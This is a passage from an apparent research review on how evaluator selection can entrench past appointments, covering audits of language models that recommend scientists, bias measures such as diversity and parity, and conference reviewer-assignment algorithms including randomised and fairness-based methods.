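*Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (2022) simulates systems that are closer to a roster, because they recommend people to other people, as social networks do. It reports that interventions that seem fair in aggregate can still miss a key aim, and warns that focusing on one measure can hide side effects. For example, a journal might give group B half of all shortlist places each year, but mostly for minor papers or always to the same few people. The total would look fair, while the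 rest of the group gained no experience.

### Lotteries under quotas

A lottery removes record feedback more directly. Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy question, often fill their seats by lot from volunteers, with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region. The organisers do not need to know whether anyone has served before. FMCS's random shortlists work similarly, but without quotas.

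Suppose a funder draws ten reviewers from a pool of 80 people in group A and 20 in group B, with five places for each group. Each member of A has a 6.25% chance of being chosen and each member of B has a 25% chance, however often they have served. These chances stay the same as long as the pool does, but members of B do four times as much work on average. If half of them left because of the workload, the chance for the rest would rise to 50%, so a quota can itself create participation feedback.

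Combining quotas can also give members of the same group very unequal chances of selection. Suppose a panel of two must include one man and one woman, and one person from the north and one from the south. The pool has ten northern men, ten southern women, one northern woman and one southern man. Only one of the 101 possible panels includes the northern woman and the southern man. If the organisers draw a panel at random, those two each have a 1% chance and everyone else has about 10%. If the organisers instead choose that pair with a probability of one in eleven, and otherwise draw one of the other 100 panels at random, everyone has a 9.1% chance.

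A journal needs reviewers who understand the paper, so it can't draw them from almost all adults, as an assembly can. It could hold the lottery among people whose similarity scores are above a fixed threshold, but anyone below it would have no chance of being chosen. If entry depends on past appointments, as it does under FMCS's normal requirement of five awards, record feedback returns at the entry stage. Successor feedback can also continue, regardless of who wins the draw.

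## Audits of language models asked to name experts

The formal models show what follows if a recommender favors people with long records or members of the larger group. To find out whether real systems do this, researchers run *audits*, in which they give a system prepared requests many times and compare its answers with independent data. The most developed audits of this kind ask large language models to name scientists, and three of them share the title *Whose Name Comes Up?* Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on physicists. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested 22 models and several changes that a user could make. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models in six disciplines and varied who was supposedly asking.

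None of the three audits tested requests for a journal reviewer or an arbitrator, and Espín-Noboa and Méndez list reviewer assignment among the uses that still need testing. The closest scenario, from Barolo and colleagues, involves an organiser who wants junior and mid-career researchers for a committee. Systems like *OmniReview* rank candidates in a database, whereas a language model answering from memory can name only people in its training data, so its pool depends on who gets written about.

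### How an audit works

In these audits, researchers write one prompt and vary a single detail at a time. Barolo and colleagues asked language models for the most influential physicists who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society, then changed the number of names, the subfield, the decade or the career stage. They sent each prompt three times a day for a month. They looked up every name in the society's publication records, which go back to 1893, and in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. They used software to guess each person's gender and ethnicity from the name.

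Espín-Noboa and Méndez score the answers with nine measures. Four of them matter most here, and each runs from 0 to 1:

- *Factual accuracy* is the share of distinct names that match a real author in the database.
- *Consistency* is the number of names that two successive lists have in common, divided by the number that appear on either. Two lists of five that share four names score 4/6, or 0.67.
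- *Diversity* measures how evenly a list is spread over categories such as men and women. If *p* is a category's share of the list and there are F categories, diversity is −Σ *p* log *p* / log F.
- *Parity* measures how closely the list matches the makeup of the field. If *q* is a category's share of the field, parity is 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|.

Diversity and parity can move in opposite directions. The table shows the results of both formulas for lists of 20 people from an invented field that is 80% men.

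| Men on the list | Women on the list | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |

An all-male list has higher parity than one split evenly between men and women, because the field is mostly male. Parity is therefore close to equal selection rates, while diversity resembles a quota of equal numbers. An institution has to choose between the two before it can use an audit to judge whether a model does well.

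Both measures count only names that match real people, because otherwise a model could score well by inventing a varied list. *Remembering Unequally* (2025), an audit that asked models for scholars' co-authors, reproduces one answer in which DeepSeek R1 offered 13 "hypothetical examples", including Rajesh Kumar, Fatima Al-Mansoori and Grace O'Connor.

Name matching produces both false matches and missed matches. Espín-Noboa and Méndez count a name as real if any author in the database has it, even if the model's answer refers to someone else. Their APS records end in 2020, so a physicist who first published in an APS journal in 2021 would count as invented. This cutoff makes the models look worse at naming early-career researchers than they are.

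### Six models on physicists

Most of the models that Barolo and colleagues tested named real physicists more than 80% of the time when asked for top experts, or for experts from a subfield or decade. Accuracy varied widely between fields. When Mixtral 8x7B was asked for experts in condensed matter and materials physics, which has about 86,000 authors in the database, 95% of the names were real, compared with only 32% for physics education research, which has about 1,000 authors. A journal in a small field, which probably has the most trouble finding reviewers, would get the least reliable suggestions.

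Models supplied real names more reliably than correct details. When Barolo and colleagues asked for a paper by each expert in a subfield, hardly any answers gave a real paper with the right author and field. Gemma 2 9B gave the same identifier for every physics education researcher, and it did not belong to any publication.

The people named were unusually prominent. On average, they ranked at or above the 70th percentile of APS authors for publications, citations and h-index, and those on lists of five ranked above the 90th for publications and citations. About half of Gemma's recommendations were Nobel laureates, compared with roughly three in 10,000 academics overall. Much of this is to be expected, because the prompt asked for the most influential physicists.

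Requests for early-career researchers are a better test because fame is not part of the request. Llama 3 8B was the best model at matching the requested career stage, but only slightly more than half of the names it gave did so. Most models were more accurate when asked for senior people. An editor who asks such a model for new reviewers may therefore get established ones, which would strengthen record feedback.

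The gender balance of the lists roughly matched the field's on average, but four of the six models named only men when asked for the top five. All six named a smaller share of people with Asian names, and a larger share with white names, than the APS records contain. Scholars based in the United States made up 30% of the authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task.

These comparisons use everyone who has published in the society's journals rather than an equally prominent group of physicists, so they cannot separate a model's own bias from inequalities in who became prominent. For an appointment, the right comparison would be with the people qualified to do the job.

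When asked for someone similar to a given scientist, in this case a randomly chosen man with a Spanish name, the Llama models suggested people with Latino names, apparently based on his name instead of his research record. An institution that asked for "someone like our last arbitrator" could get people who resemble that arbitrator in ways unrelated to expertise.

The models also differed in how much their lists changed between runs, even though Barolo and colleagues had set the *temperature*, which controls randomness, to zero. Mixtral returned the same names every time, while successive lists from Llama 3.1 70B had an average overlap of 0.30. If many journals used a model like Mixtral with similar prompts, they would all approach the same people.

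### What a user can improve, and at what cost

Espín-Noboa and Méndez asked whether users could get better lists without retraining the model. They changed the temperature, added requirements about the makeup of the list, and turned on web search in two of Google's Gemini models. Before these changes, the most accurate models, which were from DeepSeek, named real physicists about 90% of the time.

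| Change by the user | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Little | Fewer usable lists, less consistency and accuracy |
| Request for a gender-balanced list | More gender diversity | Less accuracy, more refusals |
| Request for women only | More ethnic diversity | Much less accuracy and parity |
| Web search | Small gains in accuracy | Fewer usable lists, less diversity |
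| Web search and a request for a diverse list | More diversity and parity than with search alone | Less accuracy, fewer usable lists |

Asking for a balanced list raised gender diversity but hardly changed gender parity. In the invented field, for example, going from 19 men and one woman to 13 men and seven women leaves parity at 0.85, because the first list has too few women for the field and the second has too many. A general request for diversity was less effective than a specific one. It improved the mix of men and women but did not reliably improve the mix of ethnicities or levels of prominence.

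Accuracy fell most when users asked only for women, only for people with names perceived as Black, or only for scholars with few citations. An editor who asks for ten women but can trace only six has fewer candidates to choose from, so the request helps less than the diversity score suggests. Some models refused requests based on ethnicity, calling them discriminatory.

Web search kept accuracy high and sometimes raised it slightly, but it often led models to give answers that were not usable lists. It also made the people named more alike. Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest that this is because senior scholars and those in developed countries are more visible online. Search could speed up record feedback too, though none of the three audits tested this. Without search, a model's answers cannot reflect a new appointment until its developers retrain it, whereas a model with search might find the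 announcement the next day.

A higher temperature changed which names appeared without changing the mix of people. That would do little for a group the model rarely names, but it could still matter to individuals. If the model rotates among 50 similar professors instead of always naming the same five, more people gain experience.

### Who is asking, and for how many names

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user was either a doctoral student seeking an adviser or a director seeking staff. They placed this user in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa, and wrote in English, German or Spanish. They also varied the discipline, the subfield, the seniority of the professors requested and the number of names. They sent each of the resulting 2,160 prompts ten times to all 43 models, for a total of 928,800 requests.

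The choice of model largely determined whether the answer was a usable list, but had little effect on the list's diversity and parity. It accounted for only 2 to 7% of the variation that the analysis could explain in four main measures of these qualities. An institution is therefore unlikely to get a much more representative list by switching suppliers. Two models can have the same average parity and still name entirely different people, so the result does not show whether they would overlook the same candidates.

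The number of names requested had some of the largest effects. Asking for ten professors instead of one lowered the share of names from the right field by about 42 percentage points. It also raised gender parity by about 0.20, but this does not mean that longer lists are less biased, because one person cannot match the proportions of a field. In a fair lottery from a field that is 80% men, average parity would rise by 0.22, from 0.68 for a list of one to 0.90 for a list of ten, even though everyone has the same chance of being drawn.

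Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues recognise that this effect is structural, but they also note that the models that did well on both quality and representation reached only 2.2 to 2.4 out of 4 on the summed parity scores for gender, ethnicity, publications and citations. No model could have reached 4, because a third of the prompts asked for a single name. Randomly drawn lists of the same length would be a fairer standard.

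The user's location affected the lists more than language or role did. Users in Japan got the least varied lists and the most cited scholars, although confusion between people with similar romanised names may have inflated those citation counts. Compared with users in Germany, users in Japan were given scholars from their own country more often, and users in Ecuador less often. The audit counts a foreign scholar as an error, but the prompt never asks for a local one, and a student in Ecuador may well want an adviser abroad.

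The models still had trouble matching the requested career stage. They matched it about 33 percentage points more often for senior professors than for junior ones. Some of the gap may come from defining "junior" as no more than ten years since a first publication. Under that definition, an assistant professor who first published as a student 12 years ago would count as a mistake.

The results on ethnicity are less certain than those on gender. When two people independently assigned an ethnicity to 100 scholars from their names alone, they agreed on only 64. Small differences in ethnic parity between prompts could come from how the names were labeled.

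All the models in these three audits date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well invent fewer names, but it is less clear that they will name different kinds of people, because in the third audit larger and more accurate models were not noticeably more representative.

### A study that found no such bias

In *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), Tian and colleagues found no evidence that language models disproportionately recommend male, white or developed-country scholars. They asked the models to name 50 real scholars in a field, each with a famous paper, and repeated every request at three times of day.

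The findings on gender conflict less than they appear to, because Barolo and colleagues also found that lists matched the field's gender balance on average. Their all-male results came from lists of five, and a model that names only men in its top five may include women further down a list of 50.

An audit also needs enough data to detect bias. If a field is 20% women, fair draws of 50 people would include between 5 and 15 women about 95% of the time. A single list of 50 with seven women would therefore be no evidence of bias, even if the model was choosing women a third less often than it should. Repeating the question adds little information if the model keeps giving the same names.

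The two studies may disagree about ethnicity and country because they use different comparison groups. If half the scholars on a list work in the United States, the list over-represents them relative to authors in APS journals, 30% of whom work there. The same list might match the world's most cited researchers quite closely. Both studies could therefore be right about the same list if one compares it with the field and the other with a different population. A direct test would give both sets of prompts to the same models and score the answers against the same database.

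### Tests that change one thing at a time

Real scientists differ in many ways at once, so an audit of real names cannot show which difference led a model to choose someone. Controlled tests solve this by changing chosen details and keeping everything else the same. *Prestige over merit* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini by having it review the same manuscripts under 40 invented author names and four institutions, across ten fields. The study collected 402,500 responses, including some to manuscripts with no author information. The model tended to favour authors from prestigious institutions. It was acting as the reviewer, not recommending one, so the result bears on successor feedback.

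Two other tests concern the choice of papers, not of evaluators. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (September 2026) examines whether signs of authority influence which papers models recommend. The researchers put 250 computer-science queries to eight models, with neutral instructions or with mild or strong instructions against bias, and collected 17,898 observations. If a recommendation changes with the information about a paper's authority, how much bias this shows depends on how often the models change their answers when the input stays the same, and on whether the authority information accurately reflects the paper's quality. A similar test for evaluators would attach different numbers of past appointments to the same CV.

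In *Who Gets Cited?*, Jiangen He (2025) varied the proportion of men and women who wrote the candidate references. The models preferred whichever group was in the majority. Faw and colleagues similarly assume that members of hiring committees rate a group more highly the larger its share. If models show the same preference when recommending evaluators, early imbalances could grow.

A preference for whichever group is in the majority has different long-run effects from a fixed preference for men, even when the two produce the same result in one round. Suppose a pool is 60% men and each round's selections become the next round's pool. One hypothetical model selects groups in proportion to the square of their shares, which favors the majority. Another always gives men 1.5 times the weight of women. Both select 69% men in the first round.

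| Men in the pool at the start | After three rounds with a majority preference | After three rounds with a fixed preference for men |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 84% |
| 40% | 4% | 69% |

Entrenchment requires the favoured group to depend on the starting point, and only the majority preference has this effect. An audit using a single list with 60% men could not distinguish the two models. He's method distinguishes them by varying the list, so it is more informative about feedback loops than a larger audit with a fixed list.

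### What an audit of repeated rounds would need

The three large audits repeat their prompts many times, but each repetition starts from the same conditions. No answer leads to an appointment or affects later answers. The audits show that the models tend to name people who are already prominent, which is one part of a feedback loop, but they do not measure how much a recommendation adds to anyone's prominence.

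Researchers could test record feedback with invented arbitrators, because the existing fame of real ones could affect the model's choices. They would write pairs of equally good CVs with sample decisions, ask a model to choose between them, add the appointment to the chosen person's CV and ask again. They would then repeat the sequence with the first appointment given to the other member of the pair. If the final distribution of cases depended on who got that first appointment, the model would have turned a chance advantage into a lasting one. Two comparison runs, one with past appointments hidden from the model and one with a lottery, would show how much of the concentration of appointments came from the record.

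For the test, the auditors would also have to assume how often people follow the recommendation. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which people followed biased AI hiring recommendations up to 90% of the time. Editors and law firms may behave differently, so the auditors would have to try several rates.

An audit that measures parity would need to compare each list with the original pool as well as the current one to detect a group's decline over time. In the example from Jin and colleagues, group B shrinks from 30% of the pool to almost nothing. A list that matched the current pool would have perfect parity in every round while this happened.

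Such an audit would be fairly small. Running 20 rounds 100 times from each of two starting points on five models would take 20,000 requests, about 2% of the number that Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues made. The audit would cover only feedback through records that the model reads when it answers. Feedback through training takes longer to observe, because appointments have to appear in published text and that text then has to be used to train a later model. Auditors could send the same prompts to successive models and see whether the same names return. But if models named a physicist more often over time, that would not show that earlier recommendations were the cause, because the physicists whom models name often were usually famous already.

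## Experiments with automated reviewer assignment

No one was appointed on the basis of the answers in the audits of language models. Large computer-science conferences do appoint the reviewers their software selects, and some have run experiments on the process. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), received 24,661 submissions from 76,159 authors in 2026, nearly four times as many submissions as in 2023, and had 17,886 reviewers. At three reviews per paper, each reviewer would have about four papers.

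### How a conference assigns its reviewers

Conference organisers first build a pool of reviewers. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes how ICML did this in 2020. The organisers invited about two thirds of the 3,012 reviewers in the main pool. Invitees had several years' experience of publishing and reviewing, had reviewed better than average at another conference, or had a recommendation from a meta-reviewer, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of about 20 papers. The other third were volunteers, who needed at least two papers at leading conferences and experience of reviewing for one.

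Software then computes a similarity score for every pair of reviewer and paper. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, list three usual ingredients. These are the similarity between the paper's text and the reviewer's publications (*T*), the overlap between the subject areas that the reviewer and the authors chose (*K*), and the reviewer's bid, which states how much they want to review the paper (*B*). AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference, combined them in 2022 roughly as

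S = (0.75*T* + 0.25*K*)^(1/*B*),

where *B* is 0.05 for "not willing", 1 for no bid and 4 for "eager". If *T* is 0.4 and *K* is 0.8, the part in brackets is 0.5. The score is then 0.5 without a bid, 0.84 for an eager reviewer and almost zero for an unwilling one. The eager reviewer would overtake someone with 0.8 in brackets who had not bid. Organisers usually choose such formulas and weights by judgment, after looking at a few of the assignments they produce.

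Finally, the software chooses the assignment. Let *x* be 1 if a reviewer gets a paper and 0 if not. The standard method maximises the sum of S × *x* over all pairs, under three conditions:

- Every paper gets the required number of reviewers.
- No reviewer gets more papers than their limit, which was at most six in ICML's automatic assignment in 2020.
- No reviewer gets a paper with which they have a conflict of interest, such as one by a close colleague.

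Meta-reviewers or organisers may then change individual assignments by hand.

### The highest total and the fairest worst case

Suppose three papers need one reviewer each, and Diaz, Evans and Fischer can each take one. Paper C combines two fields, and nobody in the pool knows both well.

| | Diaz | Evans | Fischer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Paper B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Paper C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

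The standard method gives A to Diaz, B to Evans and C to Fischer, for a total of 1.9, but paper C gets a reviewer with a score of only 0.1. If Diaz and Fischer swap papers, the total falls slightly to 1.8, but the worst score rises to 0.4, which is higher than in any other assignment.

*PeerReview4All* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2018) presents an algorithm that tries to maximize the total similarity between the worst-off paper and its reviewers. It then fixes that paper's reviewers and repeats the process for the next worst-off paper. Finding the exact optimum is hard when papers need several reviewers, but the algorithm guarantees the worst-off paper at least 1/k of the best achievable total, where k is the number of reviewers per paper, however large the conference. ICML used a fairness condition of this kind in 2020.

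This fairness applies to papers rather than to people who would like to review. Diaz, Evans and Fischer each get one paper in both assignments, and a qualified fourth person outside the pool gets none in either. The algorithm may still affect who reviews in later years. *PeerReview4All* argues that maximising the total is most likely to harm unusual and interdisciplinary papers. If poorly matched reviewers reject more of these papers, the people who wrote them will find it harder to build the publication record that conferences ask reviewers to have.

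### Where past selection enters

A law firm can appoint the same person every time, but a conference that limits how many papers each reviewer gets has to spread the work widely. When there are many papers, nearly everyone in the reviewer pool gets some. A feedback loop at a conference therefore works mainly by affecting who gets into the pool.

ICML's 2020 rules for volunteer reviewers contained two kinds of feedback. Volunteers needed earlier reviewing experience, which is record feedback. They also needed accepted papers, which is successor feedback because earlier reviewers had helped to accept those papers. In 2026, ICML required qualified authors to review. This is a form of reciprocal reviewing, which narrowed the field in a simulation.

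Personal contacts add to this. Ji, Bao and colleagues (2026) note in *Scholarly Data Taxonomy Management* that the main assignment platforms treat the reviewer pool as fixed. When a topic has too few reviewers, the organisers look for more through their own networks, which favours their own research communities.

Journals differ because an editor invites reviewers for one paper at a time, often with no shared limit on how many papers each reviewer is assigned, so the ranking itself can concentrate appointments on a few reviewers.

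### Past appointments as the right answer

When a model is trained on past assignments, its scores can become part of the feedback loop. *FRONTIER-RevRec*, which uses records from the publisher Frontiers, builds each reviewer's profile from the papers they have reviewed rather than the papers they have written, so each new appointment changes the profile used to calculate their next score. The researchers also removed the review records of anyone who had reviewed only one paper.

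The main test gives a system 25 names for each paper, one person who reviewed it and 24 drawn at random from people who did not. The best system, a version of the language model LLaMA2 fine-tuned on these records, ranked the actual reviewer first 56% of the time with 25 names and 23% of the time with 200.

Scoring a system by how often it picks the reviewer the editor invited can reward imitation over good judgment. Suppose ten candidates are equally qualified, and the editor always invites the one from her own university. A system that assessed qualifications perfectly would rate all ten equally and match her choice 10% of the time, while one that had learned her habit would match it every time.

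Huang and colleagues test separately how well systems reproduce editors' choices and how well they recognise qualified people no editor chose. A qualified candidate has at least one publication in the paper's specific category and substantial work in a neighbouring one. The table shows mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right people rank higher.

| Method | Finds past reviewers | Finds qualified people never chosen |
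|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, a weighted comparison of words | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| SPECTER2, a model that turns scientific texts into vectors | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3, a general model that does the same | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chain-of-Factors, which combines several kinds of match | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| The system of Huang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| A language model asked to judge suitability directly | 0.39 | 0.47 |

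TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. It reproduces past choices better than both vector models but is worse than either at finding overlooked people. A publisher that tested software only against its past appointments could therefore choose a system that is worse at finding new reviewers. The figures come from single runs, so smaller differences, such as the one between Chain-of-Factors and the authors' own system, mean little.

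The second test has weaknesses too. A publication in the right category does not make someone a good reviewer, and when scholars checked samples of the automatic categories, they judged only 78% relevant. The candidates' profiles also include papers published after the reviews, so they do not reflect what an editor could have known at the time.

### Word statistics and generative AI

The European Southern Observatory requires each team that requests a short observing run on its telescopes to nominate one member to review other teams' proposals. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026) used these nominations, rather than editors' choices, to test six methods of identifying experts. For 435 proposals and the 379 reviewers nominated for them, it checked whether each method could identify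 the nominated member as an expert on the team's own proposal, using that person's earlier abstracts or chosen keywords.

TF-IDF put the right person among the top 25 names for 79.5% of proposals, compared with 70.3% for keyword matching and 51.5% for the language model GPT-4o mini. A random list would include that person about 7% of the time. Amado Olivo and colleagues attribute TF-IDF's lead to exact technical terms such as "brown dwarf", which newer methods tend to merge with related ideas.

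But researchers reuse their own vocabulary, so testing whether a method can identify a proposal's author favours word matching. The gap was much smaller when the same methods had to rank reviewers by their self-rated expertise on the proposals they received. On a measure with a maximum of 1, TF-IDF scored 0.832, GPT-4o mini 0.811 and keywords 0.789.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. Amado Olivo and colleagues got similar results on the first test in early trials with newer reasoning models, but did not include those models in the formal comparison. Training can also make a large difference. In *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarised reviewers' recent publications as keywords and trained a vector model to match papers with these profiles. It outperformed other vector models on 1,055 of researchers' own ratings of how familiar they were with a paper. In *FRONTIER-RevRec*,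 where the methods were given only titles, TF-IDF ranked the actual reviewer first 17% of the time, far less often than the trained LLaMA2 did.

Assigning papers to reviewers who write like the author may also send them to reviewers from the author's school of thought. In Siniscalchi and Veronesi's model, referees who accept only their own type of research can keep other types out permanently. None of these tests measures whether a closer match in wording makes reviewers more favourable.

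### Assigning reviewers partly by chance

Investigations at several computer-science conferences found groups of authors and reviewers who arranged to review one another's papers favourably. A high bid on a paper raises the reviewer's similarity score for it, so these reviewers could often get the papers they wanted. Randomised assignment limits this by letting the organisers cap the probability that a reviewer is assigned any particular paper. The conference platform OpenReview has offered the method since 2021, and AAAI used it in 2022 and 2023.

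The calculation is the same as before, except that *x* is now a probability between 0 and the cap. The software maximises the expected total similarity, then randomly draws an assignment that matches these probabilities and stays within everyone's load limit. In the example with three papers and a cap of 50%, it chooses with equal probability between the assignment with the highest total, 1.9, and one that gives A to Evans, B to Fischer and C to Diaz, for a total of 1.4. This lowers the expected total from 1.9 to 1.65. A large conference usually loses less because many reviewers are almost equally suitable for a paper.

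Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) show in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* that a cap alone can leave useful randomness unused. If three reviewers suit a paper equally well and the cap is 50%, giving each of them a one-third chance adds the same amount to the total as giving two of them a one-half chance each, so the software may do either. They replace *x*, the chance of an assignment, in the total with a curve such as *x* − 0.1*x*², which NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, used in 2024 and 2025. With a similarity of 1, two chances of one half are then worth 0.95 and three chances of one third are worth 0.967, so the software spreads the chances more widely.

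*A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds further aims to this method. Its system, RAMP, rewards assignments that give a paper reviewers from different regions, and penalises those that put past co-authors on the same paper or let two people review each other's papers after bidding on them. The table compares RAMP's results on artificial data for 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers with those of the standard method and of an earlier program that handles the same aims without randomness.

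| | Standard method | Earlier program | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10 minutes | 4.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| Similarity, relative to the maximum | 100% | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| Pairs of co-authors on the same paper | 163 | 0 | 21 |
| Pairs reviewing each other after mutual bids | 86 | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer–paper pairs with any chance | 80,000 | 80,000 | 537,266 |

All of this randomization is among reviewers already in the pool. If a conference has few reviewers from Africa, RAMP can spread them over more papers, but it cannot recruit others. A journal could still test for entrenchment by choosing at random between candidates with equal scores, as Bol and colleagues did with a funding cut-off.

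### Estimating an assignment never used

Organisers who know the probability of each assignment can also estimate how well a different assignment would have worked, using the same weights as Weber and colleagues' test of fairness rules.

Suppose the coin toss produced the assignment with the highest total, and the organisers want to evaluate the fairest one, which gives A to Fischer, B to Evans and C to Diaz. Reviewers rate their own expertise on each paper from 1 to 4. Evans did review B and gave herself a 4. She had a 50% chance of being assigned B and would be certain to get it under the fairest assignment, so her rating counts double. If the coin had landed the other way, Diaz would have reviewed C, and her rating would have counted double instead. Averaged over both outcomes, both pairs get the correct weight. The estimate from one toss is very noisy, but much of the noise cancels out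 over thousands of pairs.

Fischer had no chance of receiving A, so weighting cannot supply the missing rating. That rating must lie between 1 and 4, which leaves the average for the three papers uncertain by a full point. Saveski and colleagues narrow such ranges with either of two assumptions. The first is that if one reviewer-paper pair scores at least as high as another on text similarity, bid and subject match, the reviewer's expertise is also at least as high. The second is that pairs with nearly the same scores have nearly the same expertise. The first assumption held for about 80% of the comparable observed pairs at one venue and 76% at the other, so it is only a rough guide.

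The first venue was a 2021 workshop on differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. It had 95 papers and 35 reviewers, used a cap of 50%, and weighted text and bids equally in its scores. Saveski and colleagues estimate that raising the weight on text from 50% to between 75% and 90% would have significantly increased reviewers' reported expertise, even without either assumption. Lower weights would have made little difference. Above 90%, too many of the assigned pairs would have had no chance of being assigned at the actual workshop, so the range of estimates was too wide to be informative. Removing the random draws would have changed average expertise very little.

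The second venue was AAAI in 2022, where the method assigned 8,450 papers to 3,145 senior reviewers with a cap of 52%. The ranges for this venue were too wide to be useful without further assumptions. Saveski and colleagues conclude from both venues that giving more weight to text improves reviews and that randomisation lowers their quality only slightly.

The experiments measure improvement by reviewers' own reports of their expertise and confidence, not by anyone's assessment of the reviews. Reviewers feel more expert on papers close to their own, so the choice of measure explains part of the finding. A conference that acted on the finding would rely more on what reviewers have already published and less on what they ask to review, which could make it harder for them to move into a new field.

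### A trial review instead of a track record

The ICML experiment of 2020 tested whether people without the usual credentials could review well. Stelmakh and colleagues wrote to mailing lists at five leading US universities to find master's students and junior doctoral students in machine learning. They accepted all 200 volunteers for a trial. Thirteen did not bid on any paper and dropped out. The other 187 each received one of 19 anonymised manuscripts that had no public reviews, and 134 handed in a review.

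The researchers removed the scores participants had given the papers, so that only the text of the reviews counted. Authors assessed the reviews they had received on 14 manuscripts. Members of the team read the reviews of 17 manuscripts, and an outside expert helped with the other two. The team invited the 52 people whose reviews everyone had rated as excellent, and all accepted.

At the conference, each novice reviewed three papers as an extra, fourth reviewer. A senior researcher was available to answer their questions, and they received examples of how to lead a discussion and more reminders than other reviewers. After the first reviews came in, the mentors asked the group to correct common faults, such as writing about the authors instead of the paper. Mentoring all 52 novices took about half as much work as one meta-reviewer's job.

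Meta-reviewers then rated reviews as below expectations (1), meeting them (2) or exceeding them (3), without knowing which group a reviewer belonged to.

| Group | Reviewers | Reviews rated | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 52 | 111 | 2.26 |
| Main pool | 3,012 | 11,624 | 2.08 |
| – invited by the organisers | 2,060 | 8,035 | 2.11 |
| – volunteers with credentials | 952 | 3,589 | 2.02 |
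| – from the same five universities | 305 | 1,179 | 2.11 |

The difference of 0.18 between the novices and the main pool is equivalent to raising 18 in every 100 reviews by one grade, and is unlikely to be due to chance. The novices' reviews were also two thirds longer, at 4,759 characters against 2,858, and novices revised 61% of their reviews after the authors replied, compared with 43% in the main pool. Their scores were no harsher, and they rated their own expertise slightly lower.

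Only 12% of the 52 people selected met ICML's requirements for volunteers, so most were available only because recruitment was wider than usual. The requirements also did not predict who would write a good trial review. Of everyone who submitted one, 13% met the requirements, almost the same share as among those selected, and the evaluators did not see who met them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a rule based on past appointments can exclude good reviewers without raising quality.

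Recruitment alone probably does not explain the novices' high ratings. The trial rejected 82 of 134 reviewers, and some of the reviews contained serious errors or dismissive criticism. But every novice at the conference had passed the trial and received mentoring, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of selection from that of mentoring. The novices also had fewer papers to review than the other reviewers (three each, against an average of 5.4), and the papers matched their expertise better (mean text similarity of 0.88, against 0.77). Being new to reviewing may also have helped, since first-time reviewers at NeurIPS 2020 wrote somewhat better reviews than experienced ones, though the difference was smaller. The meta-reviewers had no definition of quality, so they may have rewarded length.

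A larger experiment could invite some people at random, regardless of their trial review, and mentor a random half of those invited, to show how much selection and mentoring each contribute. The experiment would also need to recruit more widely, because nearly all of the 52 came from five prominent universities.

The trial review partly solves the problem of selective labels by producing evidence about people before anyone appoints them. It does not show what happens to them afterwards. The experiments at ICML, the privacy workshop and AAAI each covered only one round. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest studying how an early introduction to reviewing affects people's later careers, which would show whether one appointment leads to others.

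### Searching beyond the pool

*Retrieve-then-Disambiguate* (Amado Olivo, Petrecca and Kerzendorf, 2026) describes a system that looks for reviewers in the scientific literature. It finds earlier papers similar to a submission and extracts their authors. It then works out which records under the same name belong to the same person, and ranks these people by how closely their work matches the submission.

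One experiment tested a reviewer assignment system on 500 published papers in astronomy and physics, using a collection of nearly five million papers. Since nobody has a list of all the suitable reviewers for a paper, the test measured how many people with a known connection to each paper the system could find. Using the 500 most similar papers, it found 68% of first authors, 60% of co-authors and 45% of the researchers whom the paper cited. With 10,000 similar papers, these figures rose to 84%, 71% and 79%.

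The increase for cited researchers suggests that a small pool misses many relevant people. But the test counted a person as found if they appeared anywhere on a list that could contain thousands of names, so it does not show whether an editor would see them near the top. Because the first authors all had at least 20 publications in the data, the results provide little evidence about finding people early in their careers.

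Ji and colleagues search a collection of 240,000 experts with a system called TaxoReview. It arranges topics in a tree and describes each paper and person by their shares of those topics. The distance between a paper and a person is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other by moving shares along the branches.

For example, suppose a paper is half about graph neural networks, which belong to graph learning, and half about sequential recommendation, which belongs to recommender systems. If every step in the tree has length 1, topics on the same branch are two steps apart and topics on different branches are four steps apart. A specialist in graph neural networks is at distance 2 from the paper, because half of the specialist's expertise has to move four steps. Someone who works on another kind of recommendation is at distance 3, and someone who works equally on the paper's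 two topics is at distance 0. The real system learns the step lengths from the conference's papers.

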